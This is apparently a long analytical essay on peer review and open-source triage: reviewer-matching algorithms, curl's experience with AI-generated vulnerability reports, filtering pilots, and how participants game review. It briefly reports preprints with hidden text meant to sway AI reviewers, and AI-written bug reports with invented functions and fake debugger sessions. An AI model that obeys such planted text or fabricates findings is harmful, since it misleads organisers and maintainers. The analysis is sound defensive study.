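| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper a | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper b | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper c | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

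To get the highest total, reviewer 1 takes paper a, reviewer 3 takes paper c, and reviewer 2 takes paper b, about which they know nothing. (Swapping papers a and b gives the same total.) A fairness rule instead maximises the score of the worst-served paper:

| | Paper a | Paper b | Paper c | Total | Worst match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Reviewer 1 (1) | Reviewer 2 (0) | Reviewer 3 (0.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
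| Fairness rule | Reviewer 1 (1) | Reviewer 3 (0.25) | Reviewer 2 (0.2) | 1.45 | 0.2 |

The total drops by only 0.05, and every paper now has a reviewer who knows something about it.

No known method can quickly find the fairest assignment for a large conference, so the PeerReview4All algorithm approximates it. It starts with no permitted reviewer-paper pairs and adds them in order, best match first, checking each time whether every paper could now have a reviewer. In the example, it permits all of reviewer 1's pairs and then all of reviewer 3's, but reviewer 2 still has no permitted paper. Once it permits reviewer 2 to take paper c, it can assign a different reviewer to each of the three papers, so it stops before permitting any pairs that score zero.

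Whether the fair assignment is better depends on how useful a weak reviewer is. Suppose nobody with a score below 0.5 can judge a paper. The assignment with the highest total score then gives two papers a competent reviewer, while the fair one gives only one, because it moves reviewer 3 from a paper they could judge to one they couldn't. An organiser can avoid this by counting only scores above a threshold. But no rule could give all three papers a competent reviewer, because reviewer 1 is the only one who can judge paper a or paper b.

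### How often the software is wrong

All of this depends on the text scores, which are only a guess at what a reviewer knows. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) tested them against 477 ratings from 58 researchers, who rated from 1 to 5 how well qualified they were to review papers they had read in the past year. For pairs of papers rated by the same person, the team checked whether each program gave the higher score to the paper that person had rated themselves better qualified to review.

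In 261 easy pairs, the person had rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2. A rating of 2 meant that they could not make a reliable overall judgment. The programs still ordered 12% to 30% of these pairs wrongly. In 417 hard pairs, where both papers were rated at least 4, the programs ordered 36% to 43% wrongly, compared with 50% for guessing. These error rates may be somewhat high, because Stelmakh and colleagues had encouraged participants to include papers that might fool the programs.

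Newer methods do better. In *MERIT*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the kinds of expertise a paper requires and look for evidence of each in a reviewer's publications, then trained a faster model on its verdicts. On the ratings from the 58 researchers, the faster model ordered 81.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for TPMS, a word-matching system that conferences have used for years.

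Those pairs compare two papers for one reviewer, but a project with a patch to check has to choose between reviewers. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data for this comparison in *RATE*. They used text similarity to find possible reviewers for recent AI papers, emailed them, and received 1,055 usable ratings. On a small set of pairs from this data, the MERIT model picked the better-qualified reviewer 75% of the time and TPMS 66%.

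Only 43% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and 29% were 1 or 2, although the software had scored all these people's work as similar to the paper. If every paper had three such reviewers, each with an independent 43% chance of knowing its subject well, 19% of papers would have no reviewer who did. A conference should do better by choosing the candidates with the highest similarity scores, but limits on how many papers each person reviews often force it to use lower-scoring ones.

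General-purpose chatbots approve too many candidates. Yang and colleagues asked one, Qwen3.5-Plus, to assess 610 of these pairs. Its results imply that it approved about 79% of the candidates, though only 42% had rated themselves 4 or 5. The specially trained model approved about 55%, and 38% of its approvals were wrong.

Both datasets treat people's own ratings as the truth, so they don't show whether someone who chose 5 would find more errors than someone who chose 3. The software also needs past work to compare. Xu and colleagues found that most of the NeurIPS reviewers who received one paper or none either had not bid or had no known text scores, usually because the system held none of their past work. A self-taught programmer with no public record could be an excellent reviewer and still get no assignments.

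### When volunteers choose for themselves

The main argument for letting people choose their own tasks is that they often know things about their abilities that no database records. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied InnoCentive, which posts firms' research problems online and offers prizes for solutions. The study covered 166 problems from 26 firms, whose own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them. Of the 14,659 people who opened at least one problem, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won. The firms got acceptable solutions to 49 problems, or 30%.

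In a survey, 320 people who had submitted solutions rated how far the problem was from their own field on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step further away was associated with 3.3% higher odds of winning. The effect is small, with a large margin of error, and winners were about twice as likely as others to answer the survey. Still, offering each problem only to specialists in its field would have excluded some of the winners. People were more likely to submit a solution when the problem matched their stated interests, but no more likely to win.

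The successful outsiders don't seem to have been dabblers. People who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better, which suggests that knowing some other subject well helped. Winners also reported spending an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others.

The same study shows how often qualified people misjudge what they can do. The 117 unsolved problems attracted about seven submissions each, roughly 800 in total, and the firms accepted none. About two-thirds of the people surveyed had doctorates, and everyone could read the criteria before starting. Some may have known they had little chance, but many must have thought their solution would work.

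Volunteers also leave gaps when they choose what interests them. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, wanted about six reviewers per paper in 2016. According to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), 816 papers received at most five positive bids, including 278 that received at most two. The organisers could assign reviewers to those papers anyway, but a project that relied on self-selection would have left them with too few reviewers. The bids don't show whether reviewers found these papers dull or felt unqualified to judge them.

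An open request can also fail because everyone expects someone else to respond. At Meta, programmers could ask a whole team to review a change instead of naming a person. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that Meta reduced the problem by choosing one person at random from the three its software ranked highest. A volunteer project could do the same and let the person decline, so that nobody has to judge work they don't understand. Volunteers would then be asked personally, as *Nature*'s chosen reviewers were and its online readers were not.

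### Solving a problem and certifying an answer

InnoCentive could let anyone take part because the firms posting problems could check the results. Each problem came with criteria for success, and the firm's scientists judged submissions without knowing who had sent them. If a physicist's solution to a chemistry problem works in the laboratory, it doesn't matter how much chemistry the physicist knows. Reports of flaws can often be checked directly too. If a stranger reports that an input crashes a program, a maintainer can try it.

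When a reviewer reports finding nothing wrong, the maintainer has nothing to test, so the report's value depends on how qualified the reviewer is. Suppose a patch has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, which a qualified reviewer would find 80% of the time and an unqualified one 5% of the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 17% if they are qualified, but only to 49% if they aren't. If half of the reviewers are qualified but the project can't tell which, it falls to 37%.

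Letting volunteers choose what to review works much better for finding flaws than for certifying work. InnoCentive's results support letting outsiders propose answers, but the firms that used it still relied on their own specialists to decide which answers were right. A project that lets volunteers certify work needs evidence of their competence, and a record of dealing with real flaws in similar work is probably better evidence than a list of interests. In Chromium, for example, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had experience with vulnerability fixes.

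### When few people are qualified

Ji, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scholarly Data Taxonomy Management* that even perfect match scores can't help if nobody in the pool knows the subject. This is most likely to happen in small fields. At NeurIPS 2024, reviewers who specialised in bandits, a branch of machine learning about choosing between options with uncertain rewards, had notably heavier loads than most. Cui and colleagues found that AAAI's larger subject areas got slightly better matches, probably because they had more suitable reviewers to choose from.

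Sometimes qualified people exist but the organisers don't know them. In *Retrieve-then-Disambiguate*, Amado Olivo, Petrecca and Kerzendorf (2026) argue that peer review suffers from poor distribution of work rather than a lack of reviewers, since a minority of researchers do most of the reviewing. Their program finds earlier papers similar to a submission and lists their authors as possible reviewers. They tested it on 500 astronomy and physics papers by checking whether it found the researchers whose work each paper cited. It found 45% of them when it searched the 500 most similar papers and 79% when it searched 10,000.

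For each submission, the wider search also found authors with about 22,000 different combinations of surname and first initial. An organiser would still have to work out which of them were competent, available and free of conflicts. But even a somewhat shorter list could help a project whose maintainers always ask the same few people.

Finding reviewers doesn't increase the number of qualified people. Suppose only ten people in the world can judge a certain kind of proof, each gives five hours a month, and checking one proof takes ten hours. Together they can check five proofs a month. If 50 arrive in a month, 45 will go unchecked however good the matching is. Accurate matching could even make the ten more likely to quit, because it would send them every proof in their field. A similar shortage of specialists delayed PHP's memory-limit fix for months.

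### Work that crosses specialties

Human authors mostly write about subjects they have studied, so someone with similar training can usually judge all of a single author's work. An AI system's output, such as a long proof, can combine methods from fields that few people have studied together. If a pool of 10,000 reviewers has 100 experts in each of three specialties, and expertise in each is independent of the others, the expected number of people who know all three is 0.01. Related specialties overlap more than this, while unusual combinations may overlap less.

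Matching software handles interdisciplinary work badly. Ji and colleagues give the example of a paper that uses graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, to recommend products based on a customer's earlier choices. One reviewer knows these networks but not this kind of recommendation. Another works on recommendation in general and uses similar vocabulary, but lacks depth in either of the paper's subjects. Software that reduces a paper to a single point of comparison can rate both as good matches. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also warns that similar keywords can mislead in such work, and recommends that people oversee the matching.

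The obvious remedy is to split the work among reviewers. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary software research, one respondent wanted several reviewers per paper, each judging only the parts they understood. More reviewers do cover more of a paper, but not all of it. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) sorted reviewers' comments into 23 subcategories, such as the originality of the method. A single reviewer covered about five of these on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered about nine. They may have checked more than that, since reviewers don't always comment on things they found sound.

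Splitting the work also makes it easier to miss errors that involve more than one part. Suppose a paper reports an experiment on mice. A statistician confirms that the statistical test is correct if the measurements are independent, and a biologist confirms that the laboratory work was sound. But the laboratory measured each mouse several times, so the measurements aren't independent and the conclusion may be wrong. Each reviewer was right about their own part, and neither had a reason to look for this problem.

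The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of parts. Three parts form three pairs, and six parts form fifteen. Reviewers could write down each part's assumptions about the others for their colleagues to check. This would catch the problem with the mice if the statistician wrote down the assumption and the biologist understood it. It would also take more time from specialists who may already be overworked.

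## Sorting true reports from false ones

Someone has to triage every flaw that a reviewer reports, and triage is harder to distribute across a crowd than searching. Anyone can look for flaws in a program, but usually only a few maintainers know it well enough to decide what counts as one.

Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, quotes an example from the vendor Contrast Security in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to assess them all, about a year of full-time work. Contrast Security estimates that this labour would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about nine cents to produce and would cost about $36 to assess, some 400 times as much.

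For curl, half an hour would be optimistic. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team, for between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours per report. If triage takes t hours per report and a share v of the reports is true, the hours spent for each true report are

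t / v

In the first half of 2025, about 5% of the reports to curl described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours on triage for each genuine report. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could use up all of that time.

### Invented reports

Most reports to curl were wrong even before AI wrote many of them. Stenberg, posting as bagder on the social network Mastodon, gave totals for the first six years of the bounty, which began in 2019. Of 520 reports, 78 described real vulnerabilities and 104 described ordinary bugs. The team marked only 11 as "AI slop" and rejected the other 327 for various reasons.

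Other projects had trouble with bounty reports too. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) asked 90 maintainers to rate the benefits and difficulties of handling these reports. The difficulties they rated worst were pressure to review and reporters who cared mainly about money or getting a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

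Language models then let people write a convincing report without understanding the code. One report that Stenberg analyzes in his slides described a faulty function that did not exist, a crash that never happened, and a made-up debugger session. By July 2025, AI slop made up about 20% of submissions, and Stenberg suspected that AI had also written some of the other bad reports. In slides from early 2026, he put the share at 30–70%, though he found the exact rate hard to assess. He also warned that the number of bad reports could lead the team to reject real ones. The reporting site HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send in invalid reports, but newcomers could open another account.

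AI tools were also finding real problems in curl at this time. Stenberg reported in his weekly email of 17 October 2025 that the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. This was a lower success rate than the bounty's, where 35% of reports had described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, but it still gave curl about 120 fixes. The people behind the tools also worked with the maintainers to improve the results.

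### More reports, and better ones

curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Far fewer arrived, but because curl had made both changes at once, Stenberg couldn't tell which was responsible. After curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, reports came faster than ever. In April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the rate at about double that of 2025 and wrote that slop was no longer a problem. By late May, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day.

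| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 in total | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | 5% | Not published | 20% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day | 15–16% | About 43% | Almost none |

The 43% is an average for 2026 up to November. With the confirmed vulnerabilities included, nearly 60% of reports in that period described a real problem, compared with 35% in the bounty's first six years.

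Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money, but better AI models probably did more to improve the reports. Reports to other projects also improved. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) writes that AI reports to GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, were mostly slop for most of 2025 and are now mostly good, although some still include fabricated crash records.

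On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting most reports to the programme that pays people for finding flaws in its open-source projects, such as the programming language Go. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reports that automated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers and that the "vast majority" were invalid. Google still accepts reports of particularly dangerous flaws and plans an update in early 2027. Unlike curl, Google was still offering money for reports, which may explain why it still received so many invalid ones, although the two also differ in many other ways. Google's reviewers were employees, so paying reviewers doesn't by itself prevent this kind of overload.

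Better reports meant more work for curl. Two reports a week with 5% genuine give one real vulnerability every ten weeks, while seven a week with 15% genuine give about one a week. Each real vulnerability needs a patch, a search for when the flaw entered the code, and a public advisory. According to Stenberg's slides, good reports also take longer to assess, presumably because nobody can dismiss them quickly. By May he was spending almost all his working days on them.

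In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) says the maintainers rested and returned to proposed features that had been waiting for review. No emergency arose, but Stenberg could not yet say whether attackers had benefited from the pause.

The reports soon built up again, and about ten a day arrived for several days in mid-October. curl couldn't safely ignore them. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced a flaw that curl rated HIGH, the second-highest of its four severity levels. curl had published only two others that serious since 2021. Anthropic found the new flaw, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he writes that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent, so refusing such reports would have meant refusing every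 report.

### Real bugs, doubtful vulnerabilities

After that discovery, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. On 5 November an automated email delivered 45 supposed vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
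- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs.
- One was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

91% of the findings identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, nearly twice their usual share for the year, partly because curl had become stricter about what it called a vulnerability. But an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had a similar result. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the security team accepted one after several hours of work. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

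A model can show that code misbehaves, but whether this endangers anyone depends on how people use the program. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains about reports built on combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Other reports describe failures that happen every time, so any developer would notice them at once. Maintainers still have to assess all of these reports. If they refuse to give a real vulnerability a CVE, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue one.

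### Whether judging is now scarcer than finding

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers no longer owe reporters special treatment. Maintainers used to owe them a quick reply and public credit because reporters supplied an insight that few people could have had and kept it secret until the maintainers had fixed the flaw. Now maintainers and attackers can both run models that are about as good as almost any security researcher.

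Valsorda concludes that the bottleneck is assessing which findings are real, and that only outsiders the maintainers already trust can usefully help. Reading a stranger's reports is about as productive as reading a model's raw output. If so, a project gains little from volunteers who run a model on its code and send in the results, because it could run the model itself.

The evidence from curl supports Valsorda on triage but less so on finding flaws. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code and had received the Mythos scan in May, but an outside report still revealed the most serious flaw in three years. Echo's test, in which three models found mostly different flaws, also suggests that a project's own scans will miss flaws that other people's scans find. Outsiders can therefore still help, but a project has to assess many reports to benefit.

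### Checking findings before maintainers see them

Someone other than the maintainers can do much of the assessment. GitHub and Microsoft tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH, which Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

In a trial described in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that the remaining flaws were real and worked out how to fix them. This took about two days per project, which is about one hour of researcher time per report if one researcher handled each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked on every project.

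Either way, it saved the maintainers a lot of time. A maintainer of one of the projects, the image-processing program ImageMagick, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

Any such filter may also remove true findings, and the maintainers never see what it removed. Suppose 5% of Contrast Security's 3,560 findings are true, and a checker keeps 90% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. The checker passes on 498 findings, which take 249 hours to assess instead of 1,780. About a third of them are true, up from 5%, but the checker also rejects 18 real flaws. Assessing a random sample of the rejected findings would show roughly how large this loss is.

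By 15 November the maintainers in the pilot had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. The other 44 were still unfixed, although experts had confirmed them and suggested fixes. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said the hard part was now fixing flaws, which depends on maintainers' limited time.

### What entry rules cost honest contributors

Most projects can't call on seven researchers, so many set rules for submissions. Some rules make contributors do more checking, while others only reduce how much maintainers have to read.

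Projects can require a reproduction, meaning an input or short program that triggers the flaw. This rule would have stopped many of the invented reports of 2025. Producing a reproduction once took honest reporters a lot of work, but Stenberg writes that it now takes only a prompt or two. The rule adds real review if reporters run the reproduction before sending it, but it does little to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Most of the findings in Anthropic's batch were ordinary bugs, even though they came with reproductions.

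Requiring a fix with each report makes more work for contributors. It excludes people who can spot a flaw but can't repair it, and it gives maintainers a patch to review as well as a report. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading AI models patch six serious vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models rarely removed every known way to exploit a flaw without breaking something else, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. That research began in May 2026, and newer models may do better. But in November Stenberg found that only some of Anthropic's suggested patches were nearly right, and that more often it took human effort to fix the flaws.

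Disclosing the use of AI is easy for an honest person, but maintainers learn little from it when every report involves AI. If they treat disclosed reports worse, they also give people a reason to lie. Some GNOME maintainers go further and ban AI-generated text in reports. Catanzaro objects that this excludes nearly all vulnerability reports. If asked to rewrite the AI's text, someone who had found 100 flaws would need months, and would probably give up or publish the flaws elsewhere.

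Submission limits apply whether or not people use AI. In October 2026 curl lowered its limit to two open code changes per contributor. Stenberg explains in his weekly email of 24 October that he wanted people to finish each change properly before sending more. The limit doesn't affect a newcomer with one careful patch, but a productive regular may have to wait. Maintainers can spend more time on each change, although they have no more time overall. Stenberg also considered a suggestion that reporters pay a fee, refundable if the report was good, but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone.

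A vouching rule lets people contribute only after a trusted member of the project has vouched for them. This could create the trust that Valsorda thinks outsiders need before they can help with triage. But it would shut out competent strangers until they found a sponsor, and some of InnoCentive's winners came from outside the problem's field. Sponsors also have to spend time judging newcomers, so a project with few trusted members might clear its backlog of reports only to build up a backlog of people waiting to be vouched for.

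Some communities refuse material without fully assessing it. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The moderators said that these answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and that someone who knew the subject had to read them carefully to judge them. Thousands of these answers had swamped the site's volunteers. The ban saved volunteers' time, but it also excluded correct answers.

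English Wikipedia adopted a narrower rule in August 2025. Administrators may delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody checked it. These signs include references that don't exist and sentences addressed to the model's user. Careful authors lose little under this rule because they would have removed these signs, but a careless author who removes only the obvious ones can also avoid deletion under it.

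Neither rule adds any review, and nobody learns whether the rejected material was correct. This is reasonable on Stack Overflow, where someone else can write another answer, but less so for security reports, because rejecting a true report leaves a flaw in a program people are using.

### Opening triage to volunteers

Since 26 October 2026, curl has tried to involve more people in triage. It asks reporters to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity on its public GitHub page and keeps only the more serious ones private. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, each public report starts with a label showing that curl has not yet assessed it. Anyone may comment on whether a report describes a vulnerability and how serious it is, and may challenge the maintainers' verdict afterwards.

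Stenberg doesn't expect making reports public to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work. Public reports give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, so curl applies the policy only to less serious flaws.

So far, volunteers have helped most visibly with fixes. In his weekly email of 21 November 2026, Stenberg reports that newcomers were finding more ways to contribute in the public issue list, and that volunteers were picking up bug reports and proposing fixes. More than 200 people had contributed code to curl during the year, a record. Of the fourteen who had made at least ten changes, five were newcomers. Some of them might eventually join the small group that can make final decisions.

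For now, their contributions give Stenberg more to review. Many contributors use AI, and the maintainers still approve every change by hand. In the first week of December, Anthropic sent another 25 findings. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026, the maintainers put off all of them until after the next release, which already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

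## Participants who game the review

People game a review to get credit for work they didn't do, help an ally, harm a rival, or get bad work accepted. The best evidence of this comes from computer science conferences, where thousands of strangers review each other's papers and an acceptance can help an academic career.

### Credit without work

Many conferences require authors to review other people's papers, and a language model lets them do so with almost no effort. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran an AI detector on the reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The detector classified 15,899 reviews as entirely AI-written and found some use of AI in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, but in a test on reviews from 2022, the detector labeled no fully human review as fully AI-generated. If the AI-written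 reviews were distributed at random among papers with four reviews each, about a fifth of the papers would have received two or more.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, barred some of its 2026 reviewers from using AI, with their prior agreement. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of them used AI anyway, in 795 reviews. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. Many more probably escaped notice. In an anonymous survey described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI.

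AI-written reviews may still be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But AI reviewers may be more lenient. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 AI-written ICLR reviews with 9,000 human ones and found an average score of 4.43 for the AI reviews and 4.13 for the human ones.

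Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial at ICML. Reviewers allowed to use AI for limited purposes gave almost the same scores as those banned from using it. Many people in both groups used AI, so we can't infer from the trial what happens when AI writes the whole review.

A volunteer who submits an AI-written review as their own misleads the organisers even if the review is good, because they think they have a qualified person's judgment. Organisers who want an AI review can get one without a volunteer, as AAAI did in 2026 when it added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each paper.

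### Favours, sabotage and bad work

In a collusion ring, reviewers who have submitted papers arrange to review each other's and recommend them regardless of merit. This takes conference places from better papers. Some people go further and pose as other researchers to try to review their own papers. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at OpenReview, a platform that runs reviewing for many conferences, found 94 false profiles used this way.

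Reviewers can also volunteer for a paper in order to sink it, perhaps because it competes with their own work. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this torpedo reviewing. It quotes a warning that just two or three reviewers out of hundreds who object to a line of research can keep bidding for papers on it and block them all.

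An author who wants bad work accepted may instead try to manipulate the AI software a reviewer uses. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of such manipulation, describes 18 preprints containing hidden text meant to sway AI reviewers. Organisers can search for hidden text, but that search would miss another tactic the survey reports, which is rewording a paper to raise its score from an AI reviewer.

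The xz backdoor shows how patient an attacker can be. Most Linux systems include xz, a set of data compression tools that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. He gradually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish releases.

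In early 2024 Jia Tan, who had a long record of good patches, released two versions of xz with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published the evidence on 29 March, before the two versions had reached most Linux systems in everyday use. A long record of good patches is evidence of competence, but it doesn't rule out bad intent.

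### Drawing reviewers by lottery

Conference software normally chooses the assignment with the highest total match score. A reviewer who can raise their own score for a paper far enough is then certain to get it. Jecmen and colleagues replace this certainty with a lottery. Let S_pr again be the match score of paper p and reviewer r, but let x_pr now be the probability that this reviewer gets this paper. The software chooses the probabilities that give the highest expected total,

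Σ x_pr × S_pr

on condition that no x_pr exceeds a cap, q. It then draws one assignment at random in a way that respects these probabilities, gives every paper the required number of reviewers, and overloads nobody.

Suppose reviewer 1 has a match score of 0.9 with paper a and 0.6 with paper b, while reviewer 2 has scores of 0.7 and 0.8. The standard method always gives paper a to reviewer 1 and paper b to reviewer 2, for a total of 1.7. With q = 0.5, the software chooses between this assignment and the reverse, which totals 1.3, with equal probability. The expected total falls to 1.5, a loss of 12%, but neither reviewer can have more than an even chance of getting a particular paper, whatever they bid or write in their profile.

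Large conferences have more near-equivalent reviewers to choose from. On data from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the highest possible total. To keep close associates apart, Jecmen and colleagues also divided the reviewers at random into groups of 15, representing people from the same institution, and prevented any two members of a group from reviewing the same paper. This did not reduce the total any further.

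A lower match score matters only if it leads to worse reviews. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimated that review quality fell only marginally at both a workshop with 95 papers and AAAI's 2022 conference, with 8,450. NeurIPS used a randomised method in 2024, as Xu and colleagues describe, and AAAI used one in 2026. AAAI's version also gives less credit for each further increase in a reviewer's probability of being assigned a paper, which spreads the probability over more reviewers even below the cap.

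The lottery is weaker against larger groups. If three allies each have a 50% chance of getting the same paper, the paper will have 1.5 friendly reviewers on average. The cap also applies to honest specialists. If only one person in the pool can judge a certain proof, a cap of 0.5 leaves that proof without a competent reviewer at least half the time. The method also needs an organiser to make assignments, but most open-source volunteers choose their own work. Meta's practice of picking one of the three best-ranked reviewers at random would be easier for a small project to copy.

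### Finding rings and false identities

*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Shah, 2024) reports poor results from using bids to detect collusion. When ten simulated colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no detection program named a group that overlapped with the real ring by more than 31%. In one dataset, colluders could get assigned to as many as 30% of the other members' papers without being detected. Detection is probably hard because honest researchers in a small field also bid on each other's work.

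*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) proposes instead measuring how much a group's reviews change which papers succeed. A collusion ring has to change some outcomes to be worth joining, so its members can't avoid leaving this evidence. But a group of honest experts who recognise good work that others miss would change outcomes too, so an editor would still have to investigate.

False identities are hard to screen out because all 94 false profiles had working email addresses, 92 of them at reputable universities. Shah and colleagues recommend checking that a reviewer controls the account or email address that submitted their earlier papers. They also suggest examining profiles created shortly before a deadline and letting established researchers vouch for newcomers, with consequences for those who vouch for a fraud.

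Conferences also hide reviewers' names, so that authors don't know whom to pressure. In November 2025 a software bug at OpenReview exposed reviewers' names for more than 10,000 ICLR submissions. ICLR found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored every review to its state before the discussion began and gave each paper a new area chair, the person who oversees its reviews. This also erased the changes that honest reviewers had made during the discussion. Open-source projects usually review in public, so they can't rely on hiding reviewers' names.

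### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X looks for notes that people with different views find helpful, because a large political group could get its own notes published if X chose those with the highest average ratings.

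As Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the algorithm models the rating that person u gives note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term covers viewpoint, and is positive when the rater's leaning f_u and the note's leaning f_n have the same sign and negative when the signs are opposite. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. The basic rule is to publish a note only if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

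Suppose raters belong to two camps, with leanings of 1 and −1, and all are of average generosity, so i_u = 0. Let μ be 0.17, as it is in X's data. Ninety people from one camp and ten from the other rate two notes:

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | i_n | f_n | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.40 | No |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.05 | Yes |

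Note A has the higher average, but only because the larger camp likes it. (The real algorithm also pulls every estimate towards zero, which would change the figures but not the principle.)

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. Even when every rater was honest, it typically left 40% or more of the helpful notes unpublished. They then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The algorithm ignores people whose ratings often differ from its verdicts, and this filter worked while the dishonest raters were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they could shift those verdicts, and no helpful note was published.

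In simulations, saboteurs who attacked only notes with one leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and as little as 5% when honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to viewpoint. Notes with the other leaning were unaffected. The simulations assume that saboteurs can recognise a helpful note. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites other work in which accounts manipulated the algorithm by pretending to agree across party lines. It also points out that nobody has stated formally what this kind of ranking guarantees.

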